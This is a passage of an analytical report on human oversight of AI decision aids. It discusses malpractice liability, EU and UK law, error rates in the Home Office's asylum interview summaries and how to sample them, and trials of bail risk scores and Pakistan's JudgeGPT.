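These results give a radiologist who doubts an AI warning a reason to act on it anyway. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both experiments, says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 100 warnings and the AI is right about five of them. Overriding them all means missing five bleeds, and in a lawsuit the AI's correct warning would be evidence against the radiologist. Deferring every time means that 95 patients go through anxiety and follow-up tests they did not need, but hardly any of them will sue.

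The override log makes the problem worse in one respect, because it proves that the clinician saw the warning. But the software will usually have stored the warning anyway. A clinician who also recorded what they checked and why they disagreed can use that record to explain the decision.

Other experiments suggest that clinicians are in less of a bind when they override the AI in favour of ordinary care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to judge a doctor who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice and harmed a patient. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the study in the United States and extended it to Germany, where courts rely on medical experts, not juries, to judge the standard of care.

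The case concerned a woman with ovarian cancer. The AI recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

| The doctor's decision | 1,202 US adults | 1,358 German adults | 248 German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted AI advice to give the standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
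| Rejected it and gave a non-standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted AI advice to give a non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected it and gave the standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

The lowest rating in every group went to the doctor who departed from both the AI's advice and standard care. Doctors who rejected the AI's advice and gave the standard dose were rated about as highly as those who followed it and gave a non-standard dose. The test for this similarity allowed for differences of up to half a standard deviation, so a small penalty could still exist. Even the lowest average rating was above the middle of the scale.

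If a radiologist overrules a warning of a bleed and the scan later turns out to show one, the radiologist is in a harder position than these doctors, who could point to a standard dose. None of the participants in these studies heard expert witnesses or deliberated with other jurors, and most real claims settle out of court.

### Does holding someone responsible make them more careful?

There would be a case for putting all the blame on the professional if blame made people check better. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this with 96 physicians in China in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They randomly assigned the physicians to receive different statements about who was responsible. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if the advice differed from it.

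| Arrangement | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No statement | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Physician and AI developer equally responsible | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Reminder of responsibility when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made no detectable difference. Sharing responsibility equally made them worse at judging when they were right and may have made them less accurate, though the drop could be due to chance (p = 0.07). Physicians who were reminded at the moment of disagreement did best, 12.5 percentage points above those given no statement (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7).

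Each group had only 24 physicians, so the result needs repeating. The equal-responsibility and reminder groups both changed their answers more often than the group with no statement, but the equal-responsibility group scored lowest and the reminder group highest. The reminder may therefore have helped physicians choose which answers to change. Liu and Wu warn that staff might start to ignore such reminders over time.

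### What the law requires

Negligence law has not yet settled how far a doctor may rely on AI. American malpractice law generally leaves liability with the physician, while suppliers have limited exposure and hospitals may share the risk, according to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026). In England, a doctor is generally not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted the same way and their view is logically defensible. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* argues that a doctor should not be liable merely for declining to follow an AI prediction, and that liability should be possible only if using the tool was lawful and clinically appropriate. English courts may soon have to decide such questions, as Sokol reported in September 2026 that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, had received its first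 claims naming AI as a possible factor.

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Exceptions exist for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. An organisation might hope to avoid the rule by having an employee approve every score.

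In its *SCHUFA* judgment of 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a woman who was refused credit after the lender received her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, neither company might have to answer for the score, since the lender often doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

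Hundreds of acceptances with no reasons attached would suggest that a professional draws strongly on a score, while a record of independent reasons is evidence that they do not. The court's judgment concerned a probability, and it is less clear how it applies to an AI summary, which need not point to any outcome. The United Kingdom has since rewritten its own version of Article 22, and the test there is now whether a person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision.

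The EU's AI Act regulates these tools more directly, and treats many of those used in courts, asylum offices, welfare agencies and hospitals as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep the tool's logs for at least six months. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for hospitals, recommends a structured procedure for overrides. The Act has an exception for some tools that only do preparatory work, and suppliers of summary software may try to rely on it.

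The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk uses. Amendments proposed by the European Commission in November 2025 move it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital therefore has to check which date applies to each of its tools.

Under American law, some software that advises clinicians does not count as a medical device, and so is regulated less, if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations and other conditions are met. The Food and Drug Administration used to treat software that gave a single recommendation as a device. Under guidance revised in January 2026, it does not intend to enforce the device rules on such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that analyses medical images remains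 a device.

People who are able to review advice may still review it badly. The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had the whole case in front of them and still scored lower when the AI's advice contained planted errors.

Lawyers cannot pass their duties to a tool or a junior. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) advises that lawyers must understand the limits of the AI they use, protect clients' confidences, check the output as closely as the task requires, and supervise staff who use AI. Courts can punish lawyers who file invented citations. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 21 errors and found her answers to its questions "evasive, misleading, and sanctionable", according to Mealey's *5th Circuit Sanctions Lawyer $2,500 After Finding AI Errors* (2026). Eight months later the same court took a case away from Wingate but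 did not fine him.

### Summaries that the applicant never sees

The Home Office uses one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search information about applicants' home countries. In March 2026 the Open Rights Group, a digital rights charity, published a legal opinion it had commissioned from the barristers Robin Allen, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson. They concluded that parts of this practice are probably unlawful, as EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* reports.

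The barristers start from the fact that both tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" instead of indexing existing text. If a summary leaves out part of the applicant's account and the caseworker does not read the transcript, the decision may ignore relevant evidence that the caseworker must by law consider. If the summary is wrong, the decision may rest on a material error of fact. A Home Office pilot had found inaccurate summaries, and the barristers saw no safeguard requiring caseworkers to check summaries against the transcript.

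The barristers also argue that fairness requires the Home Office to tell applicants that it is using AI, explain how, and give them the summary. It currently does none of these. Applicants know what they said, so they could correct errors and notice omissions that a caseworker reading only the summary would miss. They would need time and often an interpreter, but a wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution.

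The Home Office says the tools assist caseworkers, who still make every decision. This answers the charge that a machine decides asylum claims, but the barristers' main complaint is about what the caseworkers read. The Home Office would have a stronger answer if it could show that caseworkers usually open the transcript. The barristers' opinion is advice that a campaigning organisation paid for, not a judgment, and a court might find that access to the transcript is enough.

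### When oversight rules protect the wrong people

The Home Office's reply relies on human oversight, as do most of these laws. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect, because they follow bad advice and override good advice. Green also argues that because the policies look like protection, they help agencies justify using flawed tools and shift the blame for failures from themselves and their suppliers to front-line staff.

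Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a decision at all, and to produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public could then review this justification and evidence before the agency could adopt the tool. Green does not propose letting the algorithm decide alone.

One reply is that people in these systems do more than correct errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, such as treating the affected person with dignity, giving reasons and slowing the process down. An asylum applicant may reasonably want a person to hear their account even if that person is no more accurate than a model. But having a human caseworker does not help the applicant in this way if the caseworker has no time to listen. Crootof and colleagues themselves want lawmakers to specify which role the human should play and to equip the human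 for it.

Another reply is that bad oversight can improve. An estimated 10% of the bail judges in Angelova and colleagues' study beat the algorithm, warnings beside the advice helped doctors in one trial, and reminders at the point of disagreement helped in Liu and Wu's. Green's claim that people cannot oversee algorithms is therefore too strong as a general rule. But these results fit Green's proposal, because in each case researchers had to measure performance to find out whether the oversight worked.

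The more serious objection to Green is that public review of every tool would be slow, and meanwhile overworked staff would keep making decisions without help, or with chatbots nobody had approved. A lighter version could apply the full process to tools used in detention, asylum and child protection, and ask for less elsewhere. Even then, an agency that relies on its caseworkers as the safeguard should have to show how long they get to check each summary, how many errors they catch, and what happens to those who disagree with the tool.

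## Sampling the output after roll-out: the UK asylum summaries

An agency that relies on caseworkers to catch errors in AI summaries also needs its own measure of how often the summaries are wrong. The Home Office has some of this evidence for its Asylum Case Summarisation tool, from a pilot in 2024 and from checks on a sample of summaries since it gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. It published an evaluation of the pilot, but the later figures came out only through freedom of information requests.

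The tool uses a language model to turn the transcript of an asylum interview, which can run to more than 50 pages, into a short summary for the caseworker who will decide the claim. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, based on a six-month investigation, identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

### What the pilot measured

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes two eight-week phases in the same two offices. Sixty caseworkers had the tool in the first phase and 45 in the second, and each phase had a comparison group of 15 caseworkers without it. Caseworkers logged 334 cases in the group with the tool and 95 in the comparison group. The group with the tool took an average of 23 minutes (32%) less to review each transcript, which implies about 49 minutes with the tool and 72 without it.

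Specialists read every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete. This protected the applicants, but the pilot therefore tested only summaries that had passed this check. Reviewers later scored a sample of decisions from both groups and found similar quality. That is only weak evidence about the tool in ordinary use, where nobody reads every summary first.

The surveys provide even less evidence. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers replied after the first phase, and six of the 45 after the second, so the Home Office left the second survey out. Of the 26, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information. Apparently six people (23%) were not fully confident in it. In April 2026, an MP asked about error rates. Alex Norris, then the minister responsible for asylum, gave this 23% alongside the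 9% (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*), although the 23% measures caseworkers' confidence, not errors.

The summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. Some caseworkers said this meant the summaries saved them little time. The evaluation recommended fixing the tool's known limitations before a full roll-out, monitoring its accuracy closely in the early stages and evaluating it again on a larger scale.

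Outsiders can't examine the pilot much further. In June 2026 the Information Commissioner, who rules on disputes over access to official information, decided that the Home Office could withhold further material about it (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

### The 203 checked summaries

The tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to another written answer from Norris. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) gives January as the original launch date. Home Office experts checked 203 summaries between April and July. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports the results, taken from the department's replies to information requests, and quotes the department's account of the marking rules.

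| Home Office figures since roll-out | Number |
|---|---|
| Summaries checked | 203 |
| Passed the first review | 139 |
| Failed the first review | 45 |
| Not accounted for (by subtraction) | 19 |
| Second reviews | 56 |
| Failed the second review | 30 |
| Reports to the feedback inbox in four months | 7 |

The failure rate at the first review was 45 / 203, or 22%. If the experts chose the summaries at random, the 95% confidence interval is roughly

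0.22 ± 1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 / 203) = 0.22 ± 0.06,

or about 16% to 28%. The 19 missing results add to the uncertainty. If they were all failures, the rate would be 32%. If the experts never finished marking them, it would be 45 out of 184, or 24%.

The calculation is reliable only if the experts chose interviews at random. Experts who picked long or difficult interviews would have found more failures than a typical caseworker meets, and experts who picked convenient ones might have found fewer.

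A summary goes to a second review if it fails the first or if someone flags it. The 30 that failed again are 15% of the 203, with an interval of about 10% to 20%. This may be a better figure than 22% if the second reviewers were more careful. But summaries that passed without being flagged got no second review, so the second reviewers could correct a wrongful fail much more easily than a wrongful pass. At least 11 of the 56 had not failed the first review, and these may be among the missing 19.

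Open Rights Group also says that the summaries have no quality assurance, which is hard to reconcile with the 203 checks it reports. The group may mean that the routine check on asylum decisions does not cover the summaries, as Illingworth says.

### A missing fact cannot fail a summary by itself

The experts score each summary on five criteria, but only two can make it fail. A summary fails if they judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency, meaning that it does not match the facts in the interview. A low score for relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, does not count as a failure.

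Suppose a woman says in her interview that police detained her twice for attending a banned church, and that her brother-in-law has threatened to kill her. The summary describes the church and the detentions accurately but leaves out the threat. One expert could pass it because it is consistent with the transcript and gives the caseworker a fair idea of the case. Another might fail it as useless without the threat, since the rule lets each expert decide what counts as useful.

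The rule is reasonable only if caseworkers read the full transcript and use the summary as a guide to it, because a missing fact then does little harm. Omissions accounted for most of the serious errors in the medical studies, so the 22% figure could exclude many of the faults that matter most to an applicant. The Home Office already has the relevance scores for these summaries and could publish them without checking any more summaries.

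The rule also makes it hard to compare the 22% with the pilot's 9%.

| | Pilot | Since roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries checked | All | 203 |
| What counted as a failure | Inaccurate or missing information | Not useful for orientation, or a low score for consistency |
| Share that failed | 9% | 22% at the first review |

Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* quotes the group's conclusion that both the 22% and the 15% are "significantly higher" than the pilot's figure. The rise from 9% to 22% is probably too large to be chance, but a change of definition might explain it. Unlike the pilot, the new rule does not count missing information by itself, but it does count summaries that are accurate but unhelpful. The tool may have become less reliable, or the experts may be failing summaries that the pilot would have passed. Marking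 the same 203 summaries by the pilot's definition would show which.

### Where the 0.3% comes from

Open Rights Group says that the Home Office checked just 0.3% of the summaries it generated between April and July. The Home Office has not disclosed how many it generated, so this is an estimate based on the average number of asylum cases it handles each month:

203 / (17,515 × 4) = 203 / 70,060 ≈ 0.3%.

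The tool started on 27 April, so the period was closer to three months than four. That lowers the total to about 55,000 cases and raises the share checked to 0.4%. More importantly, a case that the Home Office handles in a given month need not produce a new summary. In October 2025, about 58,500 people in total were waiting for a first decision, according to *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration. So it seems unlikely that the tool summarised 70,000 interviews in four months. If it summarised 20,000, the experts checked about 1%.

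A random sample of 203 gives a margin of error of about six percentage points whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. It therefore matters little that the share of summaries checked is still small beside the Home Office's target of checking 2% of asylum decisions, which it has cut from 3.5%. But a sample this size provides little information about rare faults or small groups. If 5% of applicants spoke a particular language, for example, the sample would include only about ten of them, too few to tell whether the tool did worse on their interviews.

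The feedback inbox can't fill these gaps. Suppose the tool produced only 10,000 summaries and 15% were faulty. Caseworkers would have received 1,500 faulty summaries and reported at most seven, or fewer than one in 200. They may not have noticed the others, or may have noticed and carried on, so having only seven reports wouldn't show that the summaries were accurate.

### Saving time and reading everything

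The Home Office makes two claims about the tool that need testing together. In March 2026 Norris said it saved 23 minutes per transcript. In April he told Parliament that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Illingworth objects that the pilot measured the 23 minutes as a reduction in time spent on transcripts, so caseworkers save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript.

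This is a little overstated. Someone who knows the outline of a claim can often read the transcript faster, and someone who conducted the interview weeks ago may need only a reminder. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher. In the implied average of 49 minutes, a caseworker could also read nearly 12,000 words at an ordinary speed, which would cover many interviews in full.

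But the average would also be 49 minutes if half the caseworkers still read for 72 minutes and the other half skimmed for 26. The pilot, which used self-reported times, doesn't rule this out. The routine quality check doesn't either, because it covers whether the caseworker considered all the documents, and a caseworker who has skimmed a transcript can still cite it in the decision. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, add that nobody requires caseworkers to verify the summary against the transcript.

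Caseworkers also have good reason to hurry. In the inspector's July 2025 survey, 84% of decision-makers said senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and only 2% said quality. The Home Office wants at least 75% of decisions to reach a satisfactory standard. Inspectors put the figure at 54% for the year to October 2025, and the Home Office put it at 62%. Few caseworkers had the summary tool then, so these figures are not evidence against it, but they make it risky to assume that everyone reads 50 pages when a summary is available.

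Computer logs could show whether caseworkers open the transcript, how long they keep it open and how far they scroll. Until the Home Office publishes such data, it can't rely fully on both claims. If caseworkers read everything closely, the tool probably saves less time than it seems to. If they skip much of the transcript, a summary that leaves out a death threat is far more dangerous, and the marking rule is too lenient.

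Open Rights Group argues that the promised efficiency has not appeared. Its analysis found that average monthly decisions since April 2026 were about 42% below the same period in 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. These figures don't show that the tool slows anyone down, because the queue had been shrinking, which leaves fewer cases to decide, and before the roll-out the Home Office had been losing about 42% of its caseworkers a year.

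### The policy search tool

The Home Office now checks its other asylum AI tool, Asylum Policy Search, even less. The tool answers caseworkers' questions by finding and summarising official notes on conditions in applicants' home countries. All asylum caseworkers have had it since July 2025. In its pilot, 50 caseworkers with the tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case compared with 30 caseworkers without it. Those with the tool were supposed to open the full policy note as well.

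The inspector found that the tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". In the inspector's survey, 138 decision-makers rated the AI tools they had used, which in most cases included this one. Seventy-two decision-makers agreed that the tools gave accurate and relevant information, and 21 disagreed.

In April 2026 Norris said that experts were still testing the search tool after its launch, and that it had no standard operating procedure. The Home Office was then working out a similar approach for the summaries. Norris's successor, Anna Turley, confirmed that the testing had stopped by August. This is a poor time to stop, because the policy notes change with conditions abroad, and a tool that worked well with last year's notes may work badly with a new one.

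Checks on the approved tools also miss staff who use other tools. Inspectors found evidence that people had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters, though managers said they had dealt with these cases. In July 2026 a judge accused the Home Office of citing an "AI hallucinated" document when it refused a claim by a Moroccan woman and her child, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). It is not clear whether either approved tool was involved.

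### The Home Office's reply and a possible inspection

The Home Office repeated to the magazine WIRED that caseworkers make the decisions. It added that it regularly monitors how the tools perform and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office* reports that the Home Office gave the Guardian a similar reply.

Publishing the evaluations would answer some of the criticism, provided they include the number of summaries generated and how the experts chose their sample. The Home Office has no plans for an independent audit because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". But caseworkers are already using them on real claims, and finding a fault early would spare more applicants from its effects. That benefit remains even though an audit might go out of date quickly if the tools keep changing.

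The borders inspectorate may provide an outside check. Open Rights Group told WIRED that the inspectorate had asked it for more information while choosing next year's topics. The inspectorate said it was aware of concerns about the tools but would not confirm which topics it was considering.

### What a sampling plan should specify

A sampling plan should first define what the sample represents. The Home Office could log every summary the tool produces and have software draw some at random each month. It could also check extra summaries from long interviews, rare languages or flagged cases, but it should report those separately so they do not distort the overall failure rate.

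How many to check depends on the question. To estimate a failure rate p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, the number needed is about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

| Aim, assuming a failure rate of about 22% where it matters | Summaries to check |
|---|---|
| Estimate the rate to within six points | 183 |
| Estimate it to within three points | 733 |
| Estimate it to within six points for each of five language groups | 915 |
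| Be 95% confident that a serious fault affects fewer than 1 in 1,000, having found none | About 3,000 |

The last row uses the approximation that finding no faults in n summaries leaves an upper limit of about 3 / n.

Checking 733 summaries at 90 minutes each would take about 1,100 hours. If the tool produced 20,000 summaries over the same period and saved 23 minutes on each, it would save about 7,700 hours, so the check would use about a seventh of the time saved. That seems reasonable, given the harm a wrong refusal can do to an applicant.

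The reviewer should read the transcript and list the facts that matter before opening the summary, so that it does not narrow the search. A second reviewer should independently mark some of the same summaries, including some that the first reviewer passed, because experts also make mistakes. Technical specialists checked the summaries in the pilot. When senior caseworkers reviewed specialists' work on decisions in the year to October 2025, they found only 38% of the assessments satisfactory.

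The definition of failure should include any missing fact that could change the decision. Reviewers should count omissions, false statements and misleading emphasis separately. If managers later change the definition, reviewers should mark one batch under both versions so that readers can tell whether a rise in failures comes from a worse tool or a stricter definition.

Managers also need to decide in advance what failure rate would make them suspend the tool, since people are tempted to excuse a bad result once everyone depends on the time saved. They also need a procedure for individual claims. If a summary fails the check after the caseworker has refused asylum, someone should compare the decision with the transcript and reopen the case if the fault could have affected the decision.

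The sampling has to start again whenever the model or its instructions change. OpenAI told WIRED that it will retire GPT-4 in January. The documents that Open Rights Group obtained name GPT-4o, a later model in the same family, so the retirement may not affect the asylum tools. If the Home Office has to switch models, the results from the 203 summaries will apply to a tool that its caseworkers no longer use.

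## Testing whether decisions improve

Checking even a well-designed sample shows only how often a tool's output is wrong. A tool can be accurate without improving decisions, because people may ignore it when it is right, follow it when it is wrong, or learn nothing new from it.

Suppose a doctor working alone gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a tool gets 90 right.

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
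|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 75 | 5 |
| Doctor wrong | 15 | 5 |

A doctor who could always tell which of the two was right would get 95, while one who deferred to the tool only when it was wrong would get 75. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, so a hospital has to measure its own doctors' decisions to find out where they fall between 75 and 95.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares decisions made by the person alone, the person with the tool and the tool alone.

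| Comparison | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Person with tool against person alone | Whether giving people the tool helps |
| Tool alone against person alone | Which decides better without the other |
| Person with tool against tool alone | Whether the person adds anything to the tool |

In Everett and colleagues' trial of diagnosis, doctors scored higher with GPT-4 than without it, but lower than GPT-4 alone. The trial used written cases with known answers. The same comparison is much harder in a real court, where nobody knows the right answer for every defendant.

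### The Dane County bail trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied their method to a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. A judge there decides at a first hearing whether to release someone on a signature bond, which requires no money, or to set cash bail. The trial randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) for each case. The county used a framework to turn the PSA's scores into a recommendation of a signature bond or cash bail.

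The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers present these interim results as an illustration of the method, not as the trial's final findings.

| | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Framework recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

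The judge agreed with the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it, but set cash bail about as often as before. So the score may have changed which defendants had to pay without changing how many had to. Whether that was an improvement depends on how those defendants would have behaved if released on a signature bond.

### Counting errors that nobody can see

A judge can get a bail decision wrong by releasing someone who then misses court, or by setting cash bail for someone who would have attended anyway. Only the first error shows up in the court's records, as in Angelova and colleagues' study. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

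Randomisation gets around part of it. The two sets of cases are alike apart from chance, so each should contain the same share of people who would attend if released. If the judge releases more of those people when the score is available, the judge must be setting needless bail for correspondingly fewer. This gives

change in errors = change in failed releases − change in successful releases.

Here is an example with invented numbers, per 1,000 defendants.

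| | Score hidden | Score shown | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released and missed court | 200 | 185 | −15 |
| Released and attended | 550 | 555 | +5 |
| Given cash bail | 250 | 260 | +10 |

Failed releases fell by 15. Five more people who would attend were released, so five fewer were given cash bail unnecessarily. Total errors therefore fell by 20. We can calculate this fall even though nobody knows how many of the 250 or 260 people given cash bail would have attended.

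A court may think one error is worse than the other. If needless bail is w times as serious as a failed release, the change in the example is −15 − 5w.

The method assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision, and that seeing the score in one case doesn't change the judge's decision in another. The first assumption could fail if the judge told defendants about their scores.

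The framework alone didn't decide any case in the trial, but the researchers could calculate its recommendation for every defendant. When the judge and the framework agreed, they were right or wrong together, so those cases don't affect the comparison. When the judge released someone against the recommendation, the outcome shows which of them was right. The only unresolved cases are those where the framework recommended release and the judge set cash bail, which made up 89 of the 943 cases with the score hidden.

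The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results the framework could have had. For example, the judge released 195 people for whom the framework recommended cash bail. If 20 of them were later arrested for a violent offence, the framework would have been right about those 20 and wrong about the other 175, giving it 155 fewer correct decisions than the judge. Even if it was right in all 89 unknown cases, it would still have 66 fewer.

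### What the trial found

| Arrangement | Compared with the judge alone |
|---|---|
| Judge with the score | No detectable change in total errors or in either type of error |
| Framework alone | More needless bail on every outcome, and more total errors when the outcome is a new violent arrest |
| Llama 3 alone | More needless bail and more total errors |

The estimates for the judge with the score were fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for types of case where showing the score would help. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag, which would have prevented only about one error in 100 cases.

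The framework alone did poorly partly because of its cut-off for recommending cash bail. Only about 5% of defendants had a new violent arrest, so a court that released everyone would be wrong about roughly 5% of them on this measure. A framework that recommends cash bail for more than a third of defendants will therefore look harsh. It may also have recommended bail because someone was likely to miss court, which counts as an error when the researchers look only at violence.

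This also explains how the result can fit Angelova and colleagues' finding that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm set to the same release rate. The Dane County framework would have released fewer people than the judge. With a more lenient cut-off, the same scores might have done better.

Which arrangement a court should prefer also depends on how it weighs needless bail against failed release. For missed hearings, the judge alone was clearly better than the framework if needless bail was considered at least 1.63 times as bad as a failed release. For arrests for violent crime, the threshold was 0.35 times. Below those thresholds, neither was clearly better, and the framework was not clearly better at any weighting between 0.01 and 100.

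Llama 3 received the same facts as the PSA and an instruction to set cash bail if the risks were "too high". Nobody defined "too high", so Llama 3's harshness is weak evidence of how harsh a current model with a defined threshold would be.

### Would the judge behave differently after a full roll-out?

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that trials like this one may mismeasure a tool's effect. Citing an earlier analysis of the trial, they report that only one judge took part and saw the score only for even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat all defendants consistently might pay little attention to a score that is missing half the time, but rely on it heavily if it came with every case.

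They model this by letting the judge's responsiveness, meaning the probability of following a recommendation the judge would otherwise reject, depend on earlier cases:

responsiveness in the next case = baseline + f(share of earlier cases with a score),

where f rises with that share. In the simplest version, the judge ignores the tool until the share passes a certain level and then always follows it. If that level were 60%, a trial that showed the score in half of cases would find no effect, but a full roll-out would change every decision on which the judge and the tool disagreed.

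Raji and Liu suggest that two other features of a trial could make judges less responsive to the tool. A judge might start to ignore high-risk labels if there were too many to act on, and might lose trust after seeing the tool make mistakes. A trial's designer influences both by choosing the cut-off and the model. This is also a reason for caution about Qazi and colleagues' experiments, because half of the recommendations some doctors saw contained planted errors.

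These are only models of how judges might behave. In Dane County, the judge did respond to the score, agreeing with the recommendation about six percentage points more often. Ben-Michael and colleagues also cite an earlier check that found no sign of one case affecting another. But a trial in which one judge saw the score in a fixed 50% of cases can't show what would happen if the judge saw it in all of them, so Raji and Liu's objection still limits what a court can conclude from the trial.

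A better design would show the score to some judges in none of their cases, to others in half and to the rest in all. It would need many judges because judges differ so much.

### JudgeGPT in Pakistan

A much larger trial randomised judges instead of cases. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, worked with Pakistan's judiciary to build JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. It searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, gives the model the ten most relevant passages, and cites them in footnotes. The 1,559 judges in the trial, all volunteers, came from 118 district courts and made up about half of the country's trial judges.

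| Group | Judges | Access to JudgeGPT | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in judicial work, and how to check it |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law in general |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law in general |

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures over three weeks, with assignments. The groups are unequal in size because the judicial academy wanted more judges to take the course.

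Training made a large difference to how much judges used the tool. Judges with targeted training sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those with general training sent 25 more. In the control group, 55% of judges said they often used generative AI, so the trial compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges were already using.

The main result is that courts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, where about 20% of judges received JudgeGPT and targeted training in the first wave, the estimated gain was 1,848 resolved cases a year, or 6.3%.

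This estimate is less certain than the results on use. Pakistan publishes case numbers by district, not by judge, and the latest figures run to December 2024. The control group and the general-training group did not start their courses until 2025. The researchers therefore compared districts with more and fewer first-wave judges, before and after the training, instead of comparing the three groups.

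The estimate is also surprisingly large. If only the trained judges worked faster, each would have had to resolve about 32% more cases (6.3 / 20), yet they sent only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks. Part of the gain seems more likely to have another cause, such as other changes in the districts where more judges took part, although drafting help might save a lot of time on a few long judgments, and the course may have changed how judges worked in other ways. Mehmood and colleagues found that districts were similar beforehand and that the result held up under several statistical checks, which makes other changes in the districts a less likely cause but does not rule them out.

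### Did the quality of judgments suffer?

Faster work would not be worthwhile if it produced worse judgments. Appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1%, but litigants may not appeal a bad judgment if they can't afford to or don't notice the error. The share of appeals that succeed would be a better measure, but it may not be known for years.

The researchers also had a GPT model compare judgments that the same judge had written before and after the training, without labels showing which was which. The model rated the later judgment as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who compared a sample agreed with the model 70.6% of the time, close to the 73.0% rate at which they agreed with each other.

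That agreement makes the measure more credible, but the measure still has weaknesses. Judges submitted the judgments themselves as part of their course. The later judgments of judges with JudgeGPT also contained more text that detection software classified as AI-written, and a GPT model may prefer writing that resembles its own. A lawyer comparing two judgments for clarity and reasoning might not notice that one had misstated the evidence. On balance there is no sign that quality fell, but nobody has tested whether the judges reached the right result more often.

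The chat logs are more worrying because in about a fifth of prompts, judges handed over a substantial part of their own work. For example, they asked which decision was right, or asked for the reasoning or the whole order with little guidance. England's judicial guidance would forbid some of these requests. Nearly 60% of prompts asked for information, and about another fifth asked the tool to edit or write something the judge had already decided.

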